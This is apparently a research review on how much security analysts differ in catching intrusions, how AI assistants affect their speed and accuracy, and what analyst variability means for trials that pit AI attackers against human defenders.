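Better information can improve accuracy while adding almost no time. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students simulated alerts with an AI system's recommendation. When the display showed only how confident the system was, participants were right 65% of the time and took 18.4 seconds per alert. When they could also open a written explanation, they were right 82% of the time and took 19.1 seconds. In the model's terms, the explanation probably raised the drift rate.

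Singh and colleagues' participants worked faster with the tool, which also raised their accuracy from 65% to 87%. The gain disappeared when they could switch between the tool's selection and the full set of facts, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

### What AI assistants do to speed

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 people with varying experience investigated two escalated alerts. Researchers randomly assigned them to work by hand or with an AI assistant made by Dropzone AI. People with the assistant finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that the first investigation took an average of 58 minutes with the assistant and 105 by hand, and the second took 30 minutes with it and 78 by hand.

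Dropzone says it commissioned the study, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) describes Dropzone as a member that supported the project but had no influence on its content. The accounts also disagree about accuracy. According to Dropzone, people working by hand scored 68% and 63%, while those with the assistant scored 97% and 85%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same scores for the assisted group but 86% and 81% for people working by hand. The accounts agree on the time savings, so these deserve more trust than the accuracy gains.

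The Alliance also reports that the assistant made analysts more "consistent". The supporting figures measure how well analysts kept up their standards from the first investigation to the second, not how much they differed from one another. The completeness of their work fell by 16% with the assistant and 29% without it. The press release and summary compare only group averages, so they can't show whether the slowest analysts caught up with the fastest.

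Other recent trials found smaller savings, and their researchers usually had a stake in the tool as well.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built an assistant for a university SOC (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*). Two of them, working as entry-level analysts, handled eight real tickets twice, once with the assistant and once without. They report a time saving of about 40%, although the total times in their table give 36%. The saving was 56% on the four tickets they first handled by hand, but only 4% on the four they first handled with the assistant, because what they learned about a ticket on the first attempt helped them on the second. A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket, which averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the assistant.

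*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Google in which 15 analysts wrote summaries of past incidents. They took an average of 250 seconds when they started from an AI draft and 310 seconds when they started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drafts came from a 2024 model and often contained errors, so a current model might save more time.

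The largest of these trials tested Microsoft's own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each. Those who saw the AI agent's verdicts finished the queue in 50.5 minutes and those without the agent in 56.9, but the difference was not significant. (The paper labels some of its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) Analysts with the agent spent about 50% longer on each malicious email.

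Bono nevertheless calculates that the agent, if it made no mistakes, would let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain comes from skipping the emails that the agent has cleared. The figure fell to 3.1 when Bono assumed that 20% of the emails were malicious, and that the agent caught 80% of those and was right in 80% of its warnings.

### Does assistance make analysts more alike?

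An assistant could narrow the differences between analysts by running the same searches for everyone, or widen them if some analysts use it well and others don't.

There are some signs that language models widen the differences between analysts. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared master's students who had help from a language model with others who didn't. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), people who scored high on a test of psychological resilience used the advice well, while those who scored low gained less, and some did worse. The study was exploratory and measured accuracy, not speed.

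Analysts also differ in how much they use an AI assistant. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month study in which 45 analysts at one SOC sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, but only some kept using it. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, analysts found editing the AI draft easier than starting afresh for 48% of the summaries and harder for 17%. An analyst who has to check and rewrite a poor draft may lose time.

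In Singh and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of times rose from 64% of the mean without the tool to 76% with it, so times did not become more alike relative to the mean. These figures give only a rough indication of how much people differ in speed, because they don't separate differences between people from differences between alerts, and 13 people are too few to establish a trend.

Assistance can also make analysts more alike by leading them to miss the same attacks. Bono deliberately had the agent label some malicious emails as safe. Analysts who saw that label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. If a whole SOC uses one assistant, an attack that the assistant misses is more likely to get past everyone.

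*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), however, found in a study of 24 participants that working with a language model reduced the number of missed intrusions. The net effect on an analyst's hit rate therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

### An alert read too late is a miss

An analyst can stop an attack only if they read the alert before the intruder has finished. If the intruder copies a customer database in an hour, a correct escalation two hours later may help with the clean-up but can't prevent the theft. If the intruder stays for weeks, even a slow analyst has time to respond.

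Slow work also leaves alerts unread. Dropzone, citing research in *ACM Computing Surveys*, says the average organisation receives 2,992 alerts a day and leaves 63% of them unaddressed. Dropzone sells a product for this problem, so it has an interest in quoting a high number, but even if the true share were much smaller, the unaddressed alerts would include some attacks.

Suppose two analysts each catch 80% of the attacks they examine. One takes 4 minutes per alert and the other takes 10, a slightly smaller ratio than the one between Layman and Roden's fastest and slowest volunteers. Each works alone for eight hours and receives a new alert every 5 minutes, 96 in all. An attack is equally likely to be behind any alert, and the intruder needs one hour after the alert to finish.

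| | Fast analyst | Slow analyst, oldest alert first | Slow analyst, newest alert first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts read | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| Alerts judged within an hour | 96 | 11 | 48 |
| Chance of catching the attack in time | 80% | 9% | 40% |

The fast analyst finishes each alert before the next arrives. The slow analyst falls 5 minutes further behind with every alert, so from the twelfth onwards each decision comes more than an hour after the alert. If the slow analyst always takes the newest alert, the delay stops growing, but half of the alerts go unread. The two analysts are equally accurate, but the fast one is two to nine times as likely to stop the attack.

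Unread alerts can also distort an analyst's scores. Suppose both analysts escalate 20% of the harmless alerts they read, which gives each a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0. If a researcher counts every unread alert as dismissed, the slow analyst's hit rate falls to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. As a result, d′ drops to 1.0 and c rises to 0.8, so the slow analyst appears less discerning and more cautious. Researchers should record which alerts each person opened, and when.

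A busy queue also changes how careful an analyst should be. In the diffusion example, the typical analyst can judge 44 alerts an hour and the careful one 31. If 44 alerts arrive each hour, the careful analyst reads only 70% of them and catches 69% of all attacks, while the typical analyst catches 95%. If 30 arrive each hour, both can keep up, and the careful analyst catches more attacks.

In most SOCs, several analysts share a queue, so a fast analyst can make up for a slow one. Analysts can also read the most serious alerts first, which helps if the detector ranks attacks above harmless activity. A lone defender with an unranked queue has neither advantage.

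## How much of the measured spread is real?

Analysts who are equally good at catching attacks will still get different scores on a short test, and a manager could mistake this for large differences in skill. Suppose every analyst in a SOC catches 80% of attacks in the long run, and each takes a test with ten attacks. About one analyst in eight will catch six or fewer, and about one in nine will catch all ten.

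This effect of luck is called sampling noise, and every spread reported so far includes some of it. The between-analyst spread is the quantity that matters. It is the standard deviation of analysts' true performance, excluding this noise.

### How to remove the luck

Suppose all analysts have the same true hit rate, m, and each sees k attacks. Their measured hit rates will then have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of m(1 − m)/k, which shrinks as the number of attacks grows. If analysts also differ in skill, the observed variance will be larger than this. Subtracting the luck leaves the real differences:

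true variance = [observed variance − m(1 − m)/k] / (1 − 1/k).

The divisor makes a small adjustment. Luck affects the score of an analyst who catches nearly every attack less than it affects an average analyst's score, so when analysts differ, the average variance from luck is only [m(1 − m) − true variance]/k. Replacing m(1 − m)/k with this expression and solving for the true variance gives the formula.

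The correction requires only the mean, the standard deviation and the number of attacks, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden's study of volunteers, reports all three. The group with a 50% false alarm rate had a mean hit rate of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.19 on 25 attacks. The observed variance is 0.0361, of which luck accounts for 0.78 × 0.22/25 = 0.0069. Subtracting this and dividing by 0.96 gives a between-analyst variance of 0.0305, or a standard deviation of 0.17. The group with an 86% false alarm rate had a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on 7 attacks, which gives a between-analyst standard deviation of 0.19.

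Real differences therefore make up about 84% of the variance in the 50% group and 60% in the 86% group. The correction supports Layman and Roden's view that the scores suggested "meaningful variance in individual analysts' abilities". Measured scores varied more in the 86% group, mostly because that group had so few attacks.

Volunteers caught 78% of attacks on average, with a large standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A volunteer one standard deviation below the mean would miss 39% of attacks, about eight times the 5% missed by a volunteer one standard deviation above it.

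The most extreme scores still exaggerate the differences, because the lowest scorers tend to have been unlucky as well as weak. The best estimate of a person's true hit rate is closer to the group's mean than their score is, by 16% of the distance in the 50% group and 40% in the 86% group. This adjustment raises the lowest score from 0.31 to about 0.38 in the 50% group, and from 0.29 to about 0.45 in the 86% group.

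The differences in false-alarm rates are also real. Correcting for chance reduces their standard deviations only from 0.19 and 0.14 to about 0.17 and 0.13. Under the experiment's earlier answer key, however, the 86% group had only two attacks, and chance alone would produce the entire standard deviation of 0.10 in hit rates.

### The working analysts

The same calculation is much less certain for working analysts. For them, the table uses the share of correct decisions because they saw so few attacks. The last column is a rough 95% range, calculated as if the scores followed a bell curve.

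| Group and score | People | Decisions scored per person | Observed SD | SD from luck alone | Between-analyst spread | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden, 50% harmless, hit rate | 25 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13–0.26 |
| Layman and Roden, 86% harmless, hit rate | 26 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.32 |
| Moosmann and colleagues, share correct | 12 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0–0.24 |
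| Kersten and colleagues, no procedure, share correct | 5 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0–0.25 |

Moosmann and colleagues' 12 analysts got an average of five out of six cases right. The variance in the number correct was 0.91, and luck alone would produce about 0.83 if the analysts were equally able. Their hit rates had a standard deviation of 0.26, the largest of any group in the earlier comparison, but with only two attacks per person, luck alone would give 0.29.

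The five analysts in Eindhoven who worked without the written procedure got between 14 and 18 of their 20 labelled alerts right. The variance of their scores was 3.3, compared with 3.0 expected from chance alone.

The two results give no evidence that the analysts differed, but they don't rule out real differences. Even if the 12 analysts' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.17, an experiment of this size would still produce a spread as small as the observed one about one time in eight. Kersten and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analysts may have been more skilled than others. In their statistical model, analyst 10's odds of a correct decision were 88% lower than analyst 1's, but even this gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

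Averaging over all the labelled alerts may also have hidden differences between analysts, since nearly everyone in Eindhoven dismissed the harmless ones correctly. On attacks alone, the scores of the five analysts without the procedure had a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.16 expected from luck. Correcting for luck gives a between-analyst spread of about 0.15, close to the volunteers' figure. But luck alone would produce differences at least this large about 13% of the time, and five people are too few to set a useful upper limit on the spread.

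Even that calculation underestimates the role of luck, because the attack alerts were not independent. Each analyst's 8 to 11 attack alerts came from only four malware infections. An analyst who recognised an infection would probably escalate several of its alerts, and one who overlooked it might dismiss them all. If analysts always escalated or dismissed all the alerts from an infection together, each would in effect have faced four attacks, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.24, which could account for the whole observed spread.

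Analysts who followed the procedure had a standard deviation of 0.07 in their hit rates, less than the 0.11 that luck alone would typically produce, so their scores are consistent with no real differences among them.

### What the correction leaves out

The formula treats all attacks as equally difficult. When everyone judges the same alerts, this overstates how much the scores vary by luck, because attacks so easy that everybody catches them, or so hard that everybody misses them, add no random variation. The correction therefore removes too much, and the true spread is a little larger than the corrected figure.

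*Cry Wolf*, the paper that describes the volunteers' alerts, reports that the share of people who judged an alert correctly varied across alerts, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in the 50% group and 0.20 in the 86% group. If the attacks varied in difficulty as much as the alerts overall, the between-analyst spread would be about 0.18 instead of 0.17 in the 50% group and about 0.21 instead of 0.19 in the 86% group.

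When analysts judge different alerts, as those in Eindhoven partly did, difficulty has the opposite effect. An analyst who happens to receive harder attacks looks weaker, and the corrected spread still includes this difference as if it were real.

The formula also assumes that each decision tests skill independently, but the alerts that Ghifiardi and Rachman's analysts judged were too repetitive for that. The alerts had 503 distinct combinations of properties, or 192 if the category assigned by the SIEM is ignored, and an analyst with one mistaken rule about a common combination could make hundreds of errors. Differences between those analysts are real in the sense that they would recur on the same queue, but they may be a poor guide to how the analysts would differ on another queue.

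### Alerts that separate people, and alerts that mislead them

Some alerts are much better than others at showing who is skilled. *Cry Wolf* measures this with two indexes from educational testing. One is the difficulty index, the share of people who classify an alert correctly, so a high value means an easy alert. For questions with two possible answers, a common target is about 0.85, which allows for guessing.

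The discrimination index compares people with the highest overall scores to those with the lowest. The researchers took the top and bottom 27% of each group, seven people at each end. For each alert, they subtracted the number of low scorers who got it right from the number of high scorers who did, and divided by seven. If six high scorers and two low scorers are right, the index is 4/7, or 0.57. Values above 0.40 are good, and values below 0.20 suggest that the question needs rewriting.

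| | 50% group | 86% group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difficulty index | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Lowest difficulty index | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Mean discrimination index | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Lowest discrimination index | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Alerts with good discrimination | 24 | 27 |
| Alerts classed as too easy | 13 | 17 |
| Alerts classed as too hard | 7 | 2 |

About half of the 50 alerts in each group separated strong performers from weak ones well. Most of the others were so easy that nearly everyone got them right, and a test of such alerts would need to be much longer to rank people.

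Luck accounts for part of the average discrimination index. A volunteer who guesses correctly on an alert also raises their own total score, which makes them more likely to be among the high scorers. Even if the volunteers had all been equally able, the mean index would have been about 0.13. The observed means of 0.30 and 0.41 are well above that, which is further evidence that the volunteers differed in ability.

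A negative index means that low scorers did better on an alert than high scorers. An index of −0.29 means that only two more low scorers than high scorers were right, and a few such results are likely by chance among 50 alerts. *Cry Wolf* may still be right to take the negative index as a sign that at least one alert was misleading.

Four of the alerts that were too hard for the 50% group involved mobile phones. A line near the end of the playbook explained that a phone abroad often contacts its home network. Volunteers who skipped that line could get all four alerts wrong, and this one oversight would lower their scores enough to make them look generally weak.

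Two other alerts showed trips within Europe that were barely possible. Many volunteers escalated them, which the researchers attribute to caution. A senior analyst in a SOC might well prefer that decision, but the test counted it as an error.

### Strong on some attacks, weak on others

An overall score can also hide differences between types of alert. Suppose one analyst catches 90% of malware attacks and 50% of web attacks, while a colleague catches 50% of malware attacks and 90% of web attacks. They will tie on a test with equal numbers of each. On a test with four malware attacks for every web attack, their expected hit rates will be 82% and 58%, although neither is better in general.

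Researchers can detect such a pattern only if each analyst judges several alerts of each type. Moosmann and colleagues' six cases were each of a different type. Three of their analysts misjudged the blocked connection to an attacker's server, and two of those three got everything else right. With only one case of that type, researchers can't tell whether these analysts had a gap in their knowledge of such traffic or made a careless mistake.

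In Eindhoven, the odds of a correct decision were 85% lower for malware alerts than for scans. The mix of alerts therefore affects both the scores and the apparent spread.

### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in the answer key add noise to analysts' scores and also favour some analysts over others. If 10% of the alerts labelled as attacks are harmless, an analyst with perfect judgement will dismiss them and get a hit rate of 90%, while an analyst who escalates everything will get 100%. These errors therefore make analysts who escalate readily look more skilled.

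In Eindhoven, one tier-2 analyst supplied the labels, and no second expert checked them. The attack labels are probably correct, since the number of alerts labelled as attacks, 22, matches the number the replayed malware produced. The labels for harmless alerts depend more on the analyst's judgement. A tier-2 analyst, apparently the same one, drafted the procedure that half the participants followed. Those participants may have agreed with the labels partly because they had learned the labeller's way of thinking.

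A single disputed label, on the Windows case, could change the results of Moosmann and colleagues' study considerably. If it were reversed, the four analysts with perfect scores would each lose a mark, and the only perfect score would belong to the analyst who gave the most valid explanations. The variance in the number correct would fall to 0.64, below the 1.13 that luck would then produce.

The volunteers' answer key also has problems. *Cry Wolf* gives the 86% group seven attacks in its text but six in a table. It also says the full collection contains 30 attacks and 43 harmless alerts, but its scenario descriptions add up to 25 and 48. According to *Cry Wolf simulated events*, the web page that hosts the alerts, the collection exists in two versions, which differ in the time between logins for five alerts. Perhaps five alerts that the researchers had designed as harmless showed impossibly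 fast travel and so had to count as attacks, which would explain why the 86% group's total rose from two attacks to seven.

Ghifiardi and Rachman warn of a subtler risk in labels taken from a SOC's past decisions. The SIEM's categories may match those decisions so closely because engineers revised the SIEM's rules based on what analysts used to escalate. An old habit could then be built into the software and look like an objective fact. They recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

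### Do the differences last?

A difference between analysts' scores can be real on the day of a test but disappear within a month, since one analyst may have slept badly or another may have just handled a similar attack. Researchers use two kinds of reliability to assess how stable scores are.

Split-half reliability concerns consistency within one session. As *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) explains, the researcher divides a test into two halves, for example odd- and even-numbered questions, and correlates people's scores on them. Each half is shorter and therefore noisier than the whole test, so the researcher adjusts the correlation, r, with the Spearman-Brown formula:

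reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r).

If the two halves of a test correlate at 0.60, the full test has a reliability of 0.75. This estimate depends on how the researcher divides the questions, and a 50-question test has more than 100 trillion possible divisions. *Uncertainty in Test Score Data and Classically Defined Reliability of Tests* (2015) describes a common solution, Cronbach's alpha, as the average of the estimates from all possible divisions.

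Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. According to *Uncertainty in Test Score Data and Classically Defined Reliability of Tests*, it is generally lower than consistency within a session when the tests are a long time apart, because the scores then reflect changes in people as well as luck.

None of the triage experiments described so far reports either figure for individual analysts. The noise correction can replace the split-half figure, because the share of the variance that is real estimates reliability within a session. That share was 0.84 and 0.60 for the volunteers' hit rates but only about 0.1 for the working analysts' proportions of correct decisions, so the working analysts' rankings mean almost nothing. The correction cannot replace testing the same analysts again.

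Research on other detection tasks offers some indirect evidence. In *XRIndex*, Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015) had untrained people look for threats in 60 X-ray images of hand luggage. When 93 of them took a test again, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.72. With that correlation, whichever of two people did better the first time would also do better the second time in about three cases out of four.

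Training does not necessarily remove such differences. Rusconi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some of the weakest screeners with training did worse than the best without it. But spotting a shape in an X-ray depends heavily on eyesight and attention to detail, whereas triage depends more on knowledge, which analysts keep acquiring, so analysts' rankings may be less stable than screeners'.

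People who judge emails are fairly consistent within a session. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for phishing emails and 0.81 for genuine ones. The participants came from a university, and these figures do not show whether they would respond the same way later.

Medical imaging is closer to triage in that trained professionals search for rare, serious problems. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports agreement coefficients of 0.63 and 0.57 for radiologists on two sets of breast X-rays, which describe consistency within each set, not whether the same radiologists did well on both. The averages changed considerably between the sets. After a first set with immediate feedback, radiologists found more cancers on the second but wrongly recalled more healthy patients.

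Test-set scores seem to be related to performance at work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 people who read breast X-rays. Those with higher hit rates on a test tended to improve more in the number of cancers they found in practice (a correlation of 0.69). Because the correlation is with improvement, it does not establish that the best readers stayed the best.

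The same study shows how hard it is to track individuals through their ordinary work. The 28 readers whose detection rates rose started at a median of about 53 cancers per 10,000 cases, and the 13 whose rates fell started at about 62. Afterwards, the two medians had roughly swapped. Luck alone would produce some of this pattern, because a reader who happens to see many detectable cancers in one period will probably see fewer in the next. A SOC that compared analysts by the attacks they caught each year would have the same problem, and it would have far fewer attacks to count than the study had cancers.

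### How many attacks does a ranking need?

The number of attacks needed to rank analysts depends on how much they really differ. If the between-analyst spread is s, the reliability of a test with k attacks is

reliability = s² / (s² + [m(1 − m) − s²]/k).

The table applies this to analysts with a mean hit rate of 0.78. The column headings also show how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen analysts would really be better, assuming hit rates follow a bell curve.

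| Between-analyst spread | Reliability 0.5 (right 75% of the time) | Reliability 0.8 (right 85%) | Reliability 0.9 (right 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17, as among the volunteers | 5 attacks | 20 attacks | 45 attacks |
| 0.10 | 16 attacks | 65 attacks | 145 attacks |
| 0.05 | 70 attacks | 270 attacks | 610 attacks |

Twenty attacks per person are enough for a useful ranking if working analysts differ as much as the volunteers did. If they are more alike, the number of attacks needed soon becomes impractical. The attacks must also be independent, so 20 alerts from four infections would not be enough.

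Ranking a whole team is easier than proving that one analyst is better than another. Suppose two analysts have true hit rates of 80% and 70%. A researcher would need to give each about 290 attacks to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If their true hit rates were 95% and 61%, about 22 attacks each would be enough.

A test mainly requires the analysts' time. One with 65 attacks and 65 harmless alerts would take each analyst about 22 hours at the ten minutes per alert planned in Eindhoven.

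## What does the spread do to an AI intrusion trial with a few defenders?

An AI system's success in attacking a defended network depends partly on how skilled the defenders are. In a trial with only three defenders, the same AI looks weak if they happen to be good and dangerous if they happen to be poor. How much this affects the result depends on the number of defenders and how much they differ in skill.

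### Who has defended in trials so far

Few published trials from 2025 and 2026 set AI agents against live human defenders, and none appears to list a hit rate for each defender.

Most tests of AI attackers have no defenders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical one. The model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version. Nobody was guarding the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI plans to build test networks with monitoring and real-time response.

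Other researchers use AI defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41–100% on undefended networks and 0–55% when an AI agent defended them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches between AI teams, 12 of them draws. The first result suggests an active defender can make a large difference, but neither study shows how much that difference varies between human defenders.

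The closest thing to a controlled trial with people is a Swedish study, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). It mainly tested automated defenders, but five people with experience in log analysis also did the task. The attacker was Lore, a tool that chooses its actions using machine-learning models and fixed rules. Each person had two hours to protect a network of 37 virtual machines by shutting machines down or cutting them off from the rest of the network. They lost points for every machine that Lore controlled and every machine they took out of service. Three people faced a version of Lore that headed straight for one target, and two faced a version that explored more widely.

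Student competitions involve more people. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) is an attacker's account of the western regional final of the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in March 2026. About 30 attackers, some of them directing AI agents, took part over two days. They faced eight student teams of about six people and one team of AI agents, which came fifth out of nine. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) reports that professionals used AI agents to attack ten student teams of eight at the national final in April. An AI team also defended and came seventh out of 11.

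Working security staff took part in Standoff, an exercise run by the Russian company Positive Technologies. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) reports that company teams from government, banking, retail, telecommunications and other sectors spent eight hours in October investigating attacks by both people and AI agents.

| Trial | Attacker | Human defenders | How chosen | Published results |
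|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyberg and colleagues | Automated tool | 5 individuals | Experience in log analysis | Averages and SDs for groups of 3 and 2 |
| Western regional final, March 2026 | People, some with AI agents | 8 student teams of about 6 | Strongest university teams in the region | Placings |
| National final, April 2026 | Professionals with AI agents | 10 student teams of 8 | Winners of regional contests | Placings |
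| Standoff, October 2026 | People and AI agents | Company teams, number not announced | Drawn from several sectors | Top three and two special awards |

The competitions had dozens of defenders, but each team produced one result, so the national final's 80 students amount to a sample of ten. The students were also contest winners, who are likely to be better than most defenders and more alike. Placings don't show how many attacks a team caught, and scores can include much besides detection. At the western final, teams also had to keep services running and complete business tasks. Standoff's judges considered the damage to a virtual business.

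NATO's cyber defence centre also brought AI agents into the Crossed Swords exercise in November 2026, but *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training for offensive operations.

Researchers have recruited larger samples to study attackers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned, tested 157 people on security challenges to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. A trial of similar size with defenders would be harder to recruit for, because it needs people who can monitor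 a network, but these studies show that samples can be larger than three or five.

### How uncertain is an average over three defenders?

Suppose defenders catch 78% of attacks on average, with a between-analyst spread of 0.17, the estimate for one group of volunteers in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. Suppose also that each defender faces so many attacks that luck no longer affects their score. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the people in the trial are typical of defenders in general. The 95% interval on their average hit rate is then

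average ± t × SD / √n,

where n is the number of defenders. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three defenders, 2.26 for ten and 2.06 for 25. It is large for small groups because a few people give a poor estimate of the spread as well as of the average.

| Defenders | Interval if the SD is 0.17 | Interval if the SD is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.42 | ±0.20 |
| 5 | ±0.21 | ±0.10 |
| 10 | ±0.12 | ±0.06 |
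| 25 | ±0.07 | ±0.03 |
| 50 | ±0.05 | ±0.02 |

With three defenders and an SD of 0.17, the true average detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. If each intrusion triggers a single alert, the AI's success rate against defenders in general could be anywhere from 0% to 64%, so such a trial can hardly distinguish a harmless attacker from a dangerous one.

The last column uses a smaller SD in case professionals differ less from one another than volunteers do. Studies of working analysts are too small to confirm or rule this out. Even with the smaller SD, the range for a trial with three defenders is 40 percentage points.

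Much of the interval's width comes from having to estimate the spread from the same three people. If the organisers knew beforehand that the SD was 0.17, the interval would shrink to ±0.19. The SD observed in three people can be badly wrong. If true hit rates follow a bell curve, more than one in five groups of three will have an SD less than half the true one, because three similar people happened to sign up. A trial with such a group would report an interval of ±0.21 or less and look much more precise than it was.

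In Nyberg and colleagues' study, the three people who faced the direct version of Lore lost an average of 2,956 points (SD 564), compared with 2,883 with no defence. The defenders reduced the damage from the attack, but taking machines out of service lost them about as many points as they saved. The 95% interval for their average runs from about 1,560 to 4,360, so people like them might typically do much better or much worse than no defence.

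For the two people who faced the exploring version, the multiplier t is 12.7. They lost an average of 2,875 points, with an SD of 365, so the interval is about ±3,300 and extends below zero, which is an impossible score. They may well have been good defenders, since the same attack caused a loss of 10,875 points with no defence, but their scores alone are very weak evidence of how other people would do.

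### Why more runs don't replace more people

Organisers short of defenders may have the AI system attack the same network more times, but the extra runs help less than they seem to because runs against the same person resemble one another.

Treat each run as one alert that the defender either catches or misses. The correlation between two runs with the same defender is

correlation = SD² / [m(1 − m)],

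where m is the average hit rate. With an average of 0.78 and an SD of 0.17, this is 0.0289/0.1716, or about 0.17. That sounds small, but it means that a defender who caught the attack in one run has an 82% chance of catching it in the next, compared with 65% for one who missed it. The second run partly repeats what the first one showed about that person.

If each defender takes part in k runs, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

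total runs / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation].

For 60 runs spread over three defenders, k is 20 and the divisor is 4.2, so the runs provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. Dividing the same 60 runs among more defenders would raise that number.

| Defenders | Runs per defender | Worth in independent runs, SD 0.17 | Worth in independent runs, SD 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 35 |
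| 10 | 6 | 33 | 51 |
| 20 | 3 | 45 | 56 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Extra runs with the same defenders soon stop helping, because they measure those people more precisely but provide no information about anyone else. If the three defenders did 200 runs each, the 600 runs would be equivalent to only 17 independent ones, and no number of additional runs could raise that above 18.

The correct interval from the 60 runs is ±0.47. Ignoring the correlation between runs by the same person would give about ±0.10. Allowing for it roughly doubles the interval to ±0.21, and estimating the spread from only three people more than doubles it again. The final interval is slightly wider than the ±0.42 in the earlier table because each person's score still includes some luck after 20 runs.

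Repeated runs can also change how defenders behave. Someone who has seen the same kind of attack 19 times will probably recognise the twentieth, and people who know a trial is under way may escalate more readily than on an ordinary shift. Their later scores may then poorly predict how they would handle a first attack at work.

Differences among defenders don't affect AISI's ten attempts per model, because there were no defenders on the network. The main variation there is in what the AI does from one attempt to the next, and more attempts are the right way to measure it.

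### Several alerts and the weakest defender

Most intrusions take many steps and could trigger more than one alert. If a defender needs to catch only one alert to stop the attack, a calculation based on the average hit rate will overestimate the chance of stopping it.

Suppose an intrusion triggers three alerts and the same defender judges them all. An analyst with a hit rate of 0.78 misses each alert 22% of the time and all three about 1% of the time (0.22³). Three analysts with hit rates of 0.95, 0.78 and 0.61 have the same average hit rate, but their chances of missing all three alerts are 0.01%, 1.1% and 5.9%, an average of 2.3%. The weakest analyst accounts for about 85% of the successful intrusions.

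A full population includes some people who are weaker still. The risks in the next table assume that hit rates follow a beta distribution, which resembles a bell curve but can't go below 0 or above 1.

| Alerts per intrusion | Everyone has a hit rate of 0.78 | SD of 0.08 | SD of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.0% |

With three alerts, a varied population lets through about three times as many intrusions as the average analyst would, and with five, about 20 times as many. The exact figures depend on the shape of the distribution, particularly on how many defenders are very weak. If the distribution were symmetrical with the same SD of 0.17, 3.0% of intrusions would get through with three alerts instead of 3.4%.

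A small trial can easily miss the spread in defenders' skill. If none of its three defenders is weak, the AI will almost never succeed, and the organisers may conclude that people reliably stop it. If one of the three is very weak, nearly all the AI's successes will come from that person's runs. Readers can't tell which of these happened if the report gives only the overall success rate.

The calculation assumes that a defender judges each alert independently. But someone who has dismissed the first alert from an intrusion may dismiss the next two for the same reason, which would raise every defender's risk of missing the intrusion.

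The risk also depends on how a SOC distributes alerts. If each of the three alerts goes to a different analyst chosen at random, the chance that all three analysts miss theirs returns to about 1%, because a weak analyst sees only one alert. A trial with a lone defender therefore overstates the risk to a SOC that shares its queue this way. But analysts who each see one alert may find it harder to recognise that the alerts are related.

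### When a difference between defenders looks like a difference between AI models

Organisers often want to compare attackers, for example to see whether a new AI model is more dangerous than the last one. If each model faces different defenders, a difference between the defenders can look like a difference between the models.

If two equally capable models each attack a different group of three defenders, with unlimited runs, and the SD is 0.17, the groups' average hit rates will differ by more than 20 percentage points in about 15% of trials. If each group has only one defender, a gap this large will appear about 40% of the time.

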